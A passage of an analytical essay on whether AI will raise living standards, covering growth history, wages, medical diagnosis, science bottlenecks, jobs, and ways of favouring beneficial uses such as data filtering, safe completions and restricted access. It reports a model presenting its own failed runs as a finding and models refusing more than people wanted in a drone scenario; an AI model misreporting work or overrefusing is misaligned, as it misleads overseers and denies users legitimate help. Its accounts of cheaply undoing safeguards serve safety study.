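James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic policy at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the historical part of the case in *The Conservative Futurist* (2023). He credits modern living standards mainly to technological progress. He regrets that progress slowed in the early 1970s, for which he partly blames regulation and weaker public spending on research, and he hopes that AI will help to restore the old pace. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) makes the part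 of the case that concerns AI. The company expects AI to speed up drug development, materials science and climate modelling, help people understand their health, and give more students personal tuition. Put together, the argument is:

1. Over the long run, new technology has greatly raised most people's living standards.
2. AI will speed up the development of new technology.
3. So AI will make living standards rise faster than they otherwise would.

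The argument is strongest if AI raises the rate of growth rather than adding to income once. For example, a better way of inventing ploughs leads to many better ploughs, each of which raises the harvest. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "invention of a method of invention" and notes that American output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. At that rate, output per person doubles about every 35 years and grows nearly 20-fold over the whole period. If AI raised the rate to 3%, people would be about 60% richer after 50 years than they would have been at 2%.

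An optimist can also admit that many inventions did harm. The first premise is only that the good has outweighed the bad so far, which is hard to deny given how many children used to die before the age of five. But that is a claim about the past, and Bostrom's urn is one reason not to assume that the next invention will be like earlier ones.

OpenAI's own statement is more hedged than the argument. OpenAI acknowledges that the economic transition "may be very difficult in some ways" and that the basic social and economic contract may have to change. It says people's lives can be much better in a world of "widely-distributed abundance", but wide distribution is part of what the argument was supposed to establish. OpenAI also expected daily life to feel surprisingly constant over the next few years, even if AI improved rapidly.

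### When the gains did not reach workers

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson accept that people today live far better than people did three centuries ago. They deny that the improvement was automatic, or that it is much of a guide to what happens in any one lifetime. Better ploughs and mills in medieval Europe mostly enriched landlords and the church. The cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, made fortunes for American planters and led to a large expansion of slavery.

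Their most important case is the British Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. Many people spent their entire working lives in this period of slow wage growth, often working longer hours and living in dirtier towns than their parents had.

Acemoglu and Johnson explain this by criticizing what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the idea that higher productivity must raise wages because employers will want more workers. An employer's willingness to pay for another worker depends on how much that worker would add to output, which can fall even as average output per worker rises. Suppose ten weavers make 100 metres of cloth a day, and an eleventh would add eight. New looms raise output to 200 metres but need so little attention that an eleventh weaver would add only two.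 Output per weaver has doubled, yet the owner has less reason to hire another weaver or outbid other mills for one. If the new looms had needed skilled attention, so that an eleventh weaver added 15 metres, the mills would have competed for weavers and wages would probably have risen.

In their account, wages caught up later in the nineteenth century because railways and other new industries created new kinds of jobs, and because trade unions and a wider right to vote gave workers more power to claim a share of the gains.

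Historians disagree about how bad the early period was. Some wage estimates are higher than Allen's, and machines were not the only cause of low living standards, since population growth and the wars with France also contributed. The gains did eventually arrive, but this supports only the weaker conclusion that AI will raise living standards eventually, if it creates enough new work or workers have enough power. New jobs may not help workers this time, because an AI system that is good enough at the old tasks may also be able to do many of the new ones.

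### From a test score to a healthier patient

Medicine is the optimists' favourite example, and Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced one of the most impressive results in the field. The company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has a single model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses, another picks up to three tests per round, and a third looks for evidence against the others' current conclusions. The fourth monitors costs, and the fifth checks the work.

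*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, retells a case that shows why the arguing in MAI-DxO helps. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, focused on nerve problems, ordered several tests and ended with a vague mixture of causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum symptoms to the patient's earlier stomach-bypass operation and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

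Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. A version designed to save money got 81% of the hard cases right, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

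These results support the optimists in one respect, because more capable models made the system better at diagnosis. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) attributes much of the improvement to better underlying models, with Microsoft's five-doctor arrangement adding to it. It also notes that the comparison left out specialists, who would normally handle cases this difficult.

Nobody has shown that the system makes patients healthier, because it was tested on case records, not on patients. It could ask for anything the records contained. A real patient may forget to mention an operation, be embarrassed about his diet, or go home before a blood test.

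The value of a correct diagnosis also varies widely by disease. Scurvy responds to vitamin C, which costs almost nothing, so once doctors diagnose it, they can easily treat it. For a patient with ALS, an early and accurate diagnosis may be a relief and allows some planning, but doctors have no cure. An accuracy score counts the two cases equally. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's assessments with those of physicians, but it has not given a start date.

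### Work that somebody would accept

Unlike medical cases, much paid work has no known answer, so a person has to judge whether the result is good enough to use. Epoch AI's staff did this in the test mentioned earlier, and no model met their standard for tasks such as designing graphics and planning research.

Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. Anyone choosing between them by the index would have missed this difference. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness if a company wants them to check their own work.

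*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of the previous round, explains why a score of 65% does not mean that a model is two thirds of the way to automation. GPT-6 Astra, running a small experiment on other models, gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models. A manager would have had to reject the report even if the rest of the experiment had been flawless.

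A model's success rate on a whole task can rise much faster than its success rate on each part. Suppose a task has ten requirements, all of which must be met, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% per requirement, about 1 attempt in 75 is acceptable. At 82% it is about 1 in 7, at 90% about 1 in 3, and at 99% about 9 in 10. Real mistakes are not independent, since one misunderstanding can spoil several requirements, but the general pattern probably holds. A model can improve for years without being trusted to do a job alone, then become good enough quite quickly. This has already happened with one of Epoch's tasks, making basic charts. Claude Fable 5.1 usually got them right on the first try, so the staff removed the task from the test and now partly automate it.

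Freelance work shows the same mixture of low success and fast improvement. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real projects, in fields from architecture to animation, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as what a professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The success rate had risen about sixfold, though Claude Fable 5 still fell short on about five in six projects.

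Flawed work can still be useful if correcting it takes less time than starting from scratch. If a report takes an analyst eight hours to write and an AI draft takes her three hours to check and correct, she saves five hours. If the mistakes are hard to find, checking might take nine hours, and she would have done better to write the report herself.

### The slowest step

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks Fable 5.2 comes close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He adds that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. The remaining tasks limit how much the whole job can speed up. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

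overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

Suppose reading, analysis and writing take 40% of a research project's time and laboratory work takes the other 60%. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the whole project goes 1.56 times as fast, and even if AI does that part instantly, the project goes only 1.67 times as fast. The tenfold speedup already provides almost everything this project can gain from better software, so any large further gain has to come from the laboratory work.

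Surveys suggest that many scientists are running into this limit. Codreanu and colleagues combined data from 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of specialised scientific models and a survey of researchers. According to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), the survey covered 637 American and British researchers. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and mostly spent the time on more research. But according to Gamble, nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. They also reported spending a lot of time checking AI output and leaning towards safer questions.

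The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and people are not always good at making such estimates. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. They used early-2025 tools, so the result is little evidence of how much time current tools save, but it does show how wrong such estimates can be.

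A growing backlog of ideas can be useful if somebody can pick out the promising ones. Imagine a laboratory that can test ten ideas a year, one in ten of which is right. If AI raises the number of new ideas from ten a year to 20, and the laboratory picks ten at random, it still makes one discovery a year on average and its backlog grows. If somebody can reliably tell which ten are more promising, the laboratory may make two. The value of the extra ideas therefore depends on judgement and on the time spent checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question facing policymakers and science funders.

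The other large studies of scientists had similar results. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises an Anthropic study of 207,049 research sessions, in which scientists used AI most where it already performed well, not on the problems they found hardest. That is sensible, but it means that heavy use is weak evidence that AI is removing the main obstacles.

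All three studies come from companies that sell the models, yet none of them overstates its results. Liao and colleagues report that 98% of their survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explains that the 250 respondents were imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI, so the figure reflects their hopes more than any actual speedup.

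Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks better AI could also shorten the slow steps. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He argued that many clinical trials take years because the drugs barely work, and it takes a lot of patients to see a small effect.

The statistics support him up to a point. The number of participants a trial needs is roughly proportional to

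1 / (size of the effect)²,

so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many people to prove it. Safety is more stubborn. If none of 3,000 participants suffers a particular side effect, researchers can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one person in 1,000. A trial of 750 people can't give that assurance, however well the drug works. And some harms take years to appear, even in a trial with plenty of people.

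Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes a case that will test both views. Robin, a system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, proposed a possible treatment for the dry form of macular degeneration, an eye disease that causes many older people to lose their sight. Robin did in hours the reading and analysis that would take a team weeks or months. But a possible treatment doesn't help patients until somebody has tested it in people, which still takes years.

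### What companies do with the time

Companies also have slow steps to complete before they benefit from a more capable model. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit. That share had not risen, even though models had become much more capable in the meantime.

The economic historian Paul David described a similar delay in a 1990 article on electricity. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but at the end of the century electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Many early adopters replaced their steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The big gains came later, after factories gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. A company that adds a chatbot to an unchanged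 approval process is at roughly the same stage as those early adopters.

But profit is an odd measure of benefit, and the 37% could understate or overstate how much the public gained. If two accountancy firms use AI to cut their costs by a fifth, and competition makes them cut their fees by the same amount, their clients gain but neither firm reports higher profits. If a landlord uses AI to find out how much rent each tenant can bear, his profits rise at the tenants' expense. The survey also counts companies rather than amounts, so a company that saved a little counts the same as one that transformed its business. It is decent evidence that AI's financial effects were not yet spreading to more companies, but much weaker evidence about whether the public was gaining.

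### Jobs that nobody advertised

A gain to a company can also leave some people worse off. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

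The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which would make the harm easy to overlook. A graduate who sends out 80 applications and gets no job doesn't appear in any count of dismissals, and she and the employers may not know whether AI played a part. The pattern also fits Acemoglu and Johnson's example of the weavers, since another employee adds less if existing staff can do the extra work with AI.

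The report names AI only as a possible cause, with good reason. The 1.5 million figure comes from comparing the actual economy with one in which an earlier trend continued, so it depends on the years used to draw that trend. Many firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been correcting for it. Interest rates had also risen sharply by 2023, which discourages hiring with or without AI. The chatbots of that year could also do far less than current ones. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates but differ in how much of their work AI can do.

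Even if AI caused the whole gap, the number of missing jobs would not show whether the public had lost overall, because customers might be paying less for legal advice or getting it for the first time. But in a market, those customers don't have to share their gain with the graduate.

### The doctor and her assistant

In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier on Security), the security writer Bruce Schneier imagines an AI assistant for a doctor. It might give her more time to listen to her patients and explain things to them. Or the managers of her practice might give her five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. He argues that market incentives, not the technology, determine which happens.

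Suppose five doctors at a practice each spend 20 minutes per patient, with 16 minutes going to records, paperwork and diagnosis and four to the patient directly. Suppose also that an AI assistant can take over the 16 minutes of other work. If all five doctors keep their jobs and their patients, each patient can have 20 minutes of a doctor's attention instead of four. If the managers fire four of the doctors, the remaining one can see five patients in 20 minutes. The practice then treats as many people as before and saves four salaries, but each patient still gets four minutes of attention.

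Schneier doesn't discuss a third possibility, which is that all five doctors could stay and treat five times as many patients in a district where people wait months for an appointment. Each doctor's day would look exactly like the bad version of his example, but thousands of people who would otherwise go without a doctor would see one. "Five times the patients" is therefore bad mainly when it is used to get rid of doctors rather than to reach people who need one. Managers in a district short of doctors also have less reason to fire any, though only if somebody pays for the extra visits.

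The choice also affects safety. A doctor with 20 minutes can ask the assistant why it ruled out a heart problem and examine the patient again, but with four minutes she will probably accept its answer. A hospital that measured the assistant's accuracy in a careful trial could therefore get worse results once its staff are in a hurry.

Incentives also affect how developers design models. Schneier thinks developers are not prioritizing fixes for two technical faults. Models are sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear, and they answer confidently without good grounds. In his view, developers have chosen to make models pleasing in these ways rather than make them serve the interests of users and society.

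Preference training can unintentionally teach a model to flatter users if the people comparing answers tend to prefer those that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it because the model had become far too flattering. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. The episode supports Schneier's account of the cause, but it also shows that commercial incentives can discourage flattery, since complaints from users helped get the update withdrawn. Companies are less likely to face such pressure over milder flattery, which people enjoy and don't complain about.

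Schneier says that technology and politics present society with independent choices, though he grants that each influences the other. Sycophancy makes them look less separate than his title suggests. It is a technical fault that engineers can measure and reduce, but it persists partly because agreeable models sell. A practice that bought the assistant to give patients more time could still get one that agrees too readily with the doctor's first suspicion. MAI-DxO's third doctor, whose job is to disagree, shows that developers can build the opposite when they compete on accuracy.

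### Health, democracy and opponents

In a 2024 essay, Amodei saw no strong reason to believe that AI would "preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace" in the way he expected it to advance health and reduce poverty. He argued that human conflict is adversarial, so AI can in principle help both sides, and he worried that propaganda and surveillance might favour autocrats. He concluded that people who want AI to support democracy will have to fight for that outcome.

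By "structurally", he meant that health should tend to improve without anybody having to defeat an opponent. He claimed that democracy has no such tendency in its favour, but he didn't predict that AI would damage it. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A malaria parasite can evolve resistance to a drug, but it can't buy a better model when researchers do, whereas a ruling party can buy one when its opponents do.

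However, whether an opponent can cancel out the benefit of AI depends more on the task than on the field. When an American health insurer uses AI to reject claims and patients use it to write appeals, both sides may write better letters without anyone's health improving. Some political work has no real opponent, such as helping people get public services they are entitled to, which Amodei himself hoped AI would do. A useful test for any proposed benefit is to ask who would lose from it and whether they could use the same tool to prevent it.

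Poverty is also less like health than that one sentence suggests. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei says he is less confident that AI can address inequality and economic growth than that it can invent fundamental technologies, because people constrain economies in so many ways. A company could invent a malaria drug that nobody opposes and still not sell it at a price a farmer in Malawi can afford.

His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is darker. He repeats his warning that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he treats the concentration of wealth as a danger in its own right. He still wants democracies to have powerful AI for their defence, but he calls it illegitimate for even a democracy to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda. This follows from the earlier contrast, since a democracy's government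 can also become an opponent of its own citizens.

The later essay also complicates what he had said about health. Of the ways people might use AI to cause destruction, he worries most about biological attacks, because they could do so much damage and are so hard to defend against. Few people would try to obstruct cancer research, but a single person with the desire and knowledge to start an epidemic could seriously harm public health.

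## Attempts to favour beneficial uses

A person who wants to start an epidemic and a scientist who wants to stop one need much of the same biology. Some developers and governments have nevertheless tried to make AI help the scientist more. The case for trying rests on four claims:

1. Developers can separate harmful capabilities from beneficial ones well enough.
2. Somebody is able to favour the beneficial ones.
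3. The advantage lasts long enough to be useful.
4. Those who do the steering are trustworthy.

### Changing the order of inventions

The idea is much older than AI. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives the early example of the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period. They developed and taught defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical.

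The modern version is Bostrom's "differential technological development". In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is technically possible. If so, trying to prevent a dangerous technology forever would be hopeless, but people might still influence which technologies arrive first. He recommended slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them.

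Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into advice for governments and research funders. They distinguish between technologies that make a risky technology safer, those that defend against it, and those that replace it with something less risky. As a precedent, they cite low-emission energy, which governments have promoted to reduce the harm from fossil fuels.

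That precedent is encouraging, but energy is an easy case. Households want electricity and have no use for the smoke, so they lose nothing when solar power eliminates it. Replacement therefore works well against side effects but does little against misuse, because someone who wants to poison a city has no interest in a harmless alternative.

Sandbrink and his co-authors say that steering technology requires people to foresee its effects and influence its timing, and find that both are sometimes possible. Speeding up a defence may not be enough by itself. If a dangerous technology is ten years away and the defence against it is fifteen, developing the defence three years sooner still leaves people exposed for two years, unless somebody also delays the dangerous technology.

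Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, emphasised acceleration in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called his approach "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy. He wanted inventors to concentrate on technologies such as secure software and protection against disease, which can keep people safe without giving a central authority more power. This approach avoids much of the argument about who may slow down whom, but it helps less when a danger will arrive before the defence against it. Inventors may also disagree about what counts as defensive, since a tool that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders.

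### Removing dangerous knowledge

The drug-discovery model of 2022 needed information about what is poisonous in order to avoid poisons. Beneficial and harmful capabilities are easier to separate in a general-purpose model, because most of the tasks it can help with require no knowledge of virology.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove potentially dangerous biology. A search for terms common in papers on such biology flagged about 8% of the training documents. In the strictest version they removed all of these, and in another they used a separate model to identify some harmless ones to keep. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. On the harder of two tests of knowledge related to biological weapons, the filtered models did about as well as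 guessing, and the team saw no loss in unrelated subjects.

The knowledge was also hard to put back. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to undo this safeguard would cost less than $100. Finding the right text might be harder for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the harmless collection of text they used, along with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make.

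Filtering does not stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no defence they tried worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The same weakness could be useful in a model that stays on the developer's computers, because the developer could let the model consult a library of sensitive papers only when it is working for trusted users.

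Filtering training data also seems to remove factual knowledge more effectively than it removes behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text has not reliably stopped models from producing it, perhaps because abuse requires no precise knowledge. Persuasion is probably similar, although the instruction to use only accurate claims did weaken false arguments more than true ones.

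Thorough filtering makes a model less useful to people who work in the filtered field. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving related biology. They removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, which spared more harmless text. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It did about as well as guessing on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Nobody proposes removing medicine from a real model, but a virology filter could make a model less useful to vaccine researchers, just as this filter would for nurses.

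Filtering training data can also fail to weaken the capability it mainly targets. Maiwald and colleagues removed virus proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. At predicting the effects of mutations, the largest model got clearly worse only for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and hardly changed for the family that includes influenza. The filtering would therefore have taken a useful tool from an HIV researcher while barely hindering someone trying to alter influenza. With the removed sequences in hand, restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80 in computing.

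Later methods try to make relearning harder or to preserve knowledge for legitimate users. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, interrupted ordinary training with steps that pushed the model away from predicting medical text. Their model then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) objects that filtering permanently destroys text with legitimate uses. It proposes leaving hazardous sentences in the training data and putting a marker before them, so that the model keeps the knowledge and learns what to refuse. This preserves the knowledge for legitimate users, but presumably also for anyone who can retrain the model to stop refusing.

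Another approach is to confine the knowledge to a removable part of the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that this gave a better trade-off than filtering but required some extra computing. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Training on virology papers always updated the virology module but only sometimes updated the shared core. Removing the module left the model with about as little knowledge of virology as one trained on filtered data.

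A developer could therefore give a virologist the full model and everyone else the core. Roland's team got five combinations of knowledge from one training run, while filtering would have needed five runs. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the method works as well at the size of the leading models. The team also expects that an attacker with enough text could recover some of the removed knowledge.

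All these methods separate one subject from another, but not harmful from beneficial uses within a subject, so somebody still has to decide who gets access to a model's knowledge of virology, for example. The choice of subject can also be abused. Ball and Hackemann warn that the same filters can serve censors, and that anyone who filters a public data set can influence other companies' models without those companies knowing.

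### Limiting the detail in an answer

A developer can also leave the knowledge in the model and control how much of it appears in an answer. OpenAI's older models mostly either answered a question or refused it, depending on how harmful the user's intention seemed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this could go wrong. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance, but refused when asked for the same information more bluntly.

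For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", which judge the answer instead of the person asking. During training, each answer to a sensitive question earns

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a general answer 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the general answer. Help can be indirect, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal.

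OpenAI tested this on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. When a prompt's purpose was unclear, GPT-5's answers were safe 9 percentage points more often than o3's. GPT-5 was also a better model in other ways, which might have explained the difference, but OpenAI found a similar pattern when it trained two otherwise matching models, one with the old method and one with the new. GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious. Among unsafe answers to questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's could do moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

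The tests show less clearly what legitimate users lose. OpenAI's automatic scoring counted helpfulness only for answers it had judged safe. If o3 told a fireworks technician everything he needed but the scorer judged the answer unsafe, o3 got no credit for helping him. OpenAI also had people directly compare answers from the two matching models. They found the new method's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the old method's 30%. But these reviewers were judging answers to other people's questions and did not need the information themselves.

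Going by the example in OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, GPT-5 would decline to give such a technician the electrical values, but would refer him to safety standards and the manufacturer's data and offer a checklist and a circuit template without numbers. A professional can probably finish the job with that, if more slowly, but a pupil doing a physics project may not know where to look next.

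Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, asked people and models about a similar case. A user is building a drone, supposedly to carry medical supplies to remote villages after disasters, and wants to maximise its range and payload. The assistant can help with everything, or it can steer the design towards reliability, performance in bad weather and accurate navigation, which suit disaster relief but are less useful for an attack.

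Of the 1,649 Americans in the study, 54.8% of those who answered consistently preferred full help, while the 23 AI models chose it in only 14.2% of their consistent answers. The models were much more cautious than the people. If the user was honest, that caution might leave a village just out of range. The study doesn't show that the public rejects caution, however, because the people were fairly evenly divided and more than a fifth changed their answer when the options appeared in the opposite order.

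Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on how many users are malicious and how much the missing detail would have helped them. If a share *p* of users is malicious, limiting the answer does more good than harm when

*p* × harm prevented per malicious user > (1 − *p*) × value lost per honest user.

If one user in 10,000 is malicious, refusing a request is justified only if the harm prevented is at least about 10,000 times each honest user's loss. Refusing detailed help with a pathogen could easily meet that condition. Refusing help with the drone probably wouldn't, because the engineering is in university textbooks and a hostile builder could learn it there with little extra effort.

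### Choosing who gets the strongest models

With differential access, a developer gives some users, such as defenders, a capability before or instead of others. Under a detailed 2025 proposal for software security, developers would encourage everyone to use low-risk models, choose and monitor the users of riskier ones, and limit the riskiest to a few users. According to the proposal, refusing everybody can backfire, because attackers may steal a model or use an open-weight one while defenders go without.

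One proposal for giving cyber defenders access to AI models ranks the defenders by how securely they could use a model and how much other people depend on them. A large software supplier scores well on both criteria, but a rural hospital scores well only on the second, because it may have nobody who can run the tool. Such a hospital would mostly benefit through the companies that supply and protect it. In the strictest scheme, a government or developer would keep the model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences.

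Anthropic's Project Glasswing was close to the middle option. Its partners included Mozilla, and choosing such partners multiplies the benefit, because one repair to Firefox protects everyone who installs the update. Anthropic now also accepts applications for access to its Mythos models.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, relies more on identity checks. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can request access for their security teams. This gives independent researchers a chance at access even if no company would have chosen them as partners. But verifying someone's identity reveals little about what they intend to do.

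Developers can evidently favour defenders when granting access, but they have found it harder to help them respond to what is found. Mozilla's paid staff could act on the findings much faster than the volunteers behind many open-source projects. Access programmes may therefore help organisations that were already well defended the most, unless the developer also pays for repairs or sends people to help.

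### The lag of open-weight models

A developer can restrict only its own model. Once a comparable open-weight model is available, attackers can download it, and nobody can recall the copies. The lag between the best closed and open-weight models therefore sets a rough limit on how long restriction works.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated in October that the gap was wider in cybersecurity.

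A British and American government test of an earlier model, Kimi K3, shows the practical effect of such a gap. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the testers had models try to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest completed the attack six or seven times in ten. On a separate set of 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20.

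The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attacking. For an attacker without special access, the practical gap may therefore have been smaller than the gap in these scores.

A lead of six or seven months helps defenders only if they can act within it. The usual 90 days for repairing a flaw take up nearly half of it. If a company waits one month for access, spends another month searching its software, and takes three months to write and test the repairs, its customers have between one and two months to install them before attackers have an open-weight model as good as the one the company used.

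Members of a restricted programme may get a longer lead because they can use more capable models than the public can buy. But many attacks don't require an advanced model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched software.

The lag could also change for political reasons. It depends heavily on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models, and either their own government or their customers' governments might object. Knowledge removal has a similar weakness, because filtering one company's open-weight model doesn't stop a rival from publishing an unfiltered one.

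### Who does the steering

A US government order in June 2026 tested whether those in control deserve trust. The Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that Anthropic disabled the models for everybody because it could not quickly identify which users were foreign. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the order came on 12 June and the models returned on 1 July.

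The government had a plausible reason for the order. The models' ability to find serious software flaws reportedly prompted it, and a government that ignored such a capability would also deserve criticism. An elected government also has a better claim to make this kind of decision than a company does. But the order took a tool from defenders as well as attackers, including in countries that the United States wants to protect. Defenders who relied on the models learned that a government they had no contract with could cut off their access overnight.

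Restriction also concentrates power. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run leading models, and that the cost of training these models multiplies by two to three and a half each year. Most other states can't keep up, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise them to negotiate guarantees of access, run open-weight models on their own computers and share resources with their neighbours. Under this advice, open-weight models protect states against the power of those who steer, although they also shorten the time for which steering provides an advantage.

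Companies hold a similar power over individuals. In Mitic's study, about 37% of participants cared most about either helpfulness or users' autonomy, but neither value ranked first in any of the 23 models. A user who dislikes one company's caution may therefore find similar caution in other companies' models. The participants were all American and the researchers chose the scenarios, so the exact percentage matters less than the similarity between the models.

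Some of these problems have ordinary remedies. A developer could publish its rules for granting access, let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company, and widen access to each model once open-weight models have caught up with it. A government could notify allies before cutting off their access, except in an emergency. Such rules would reduce the need for trust, though someone would still have to enforce them.

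Schneier, who blames market incentives more than the technology, prefers measures that act directly on the companies' power: antitrust enforcement, taxation and publicly built AI models. One such public model is Apertus, an open model that two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released in 2025.

His measures would do less about misuse. A public model would need its own rules about pathogens, and breaking up a large developer could leave several smaller ones, each needing to maintain its own safeguards. But tax revenue could pay programmers to repair open-source software that volunteers have no time to fix, which would protect people whichever model an attacker used.
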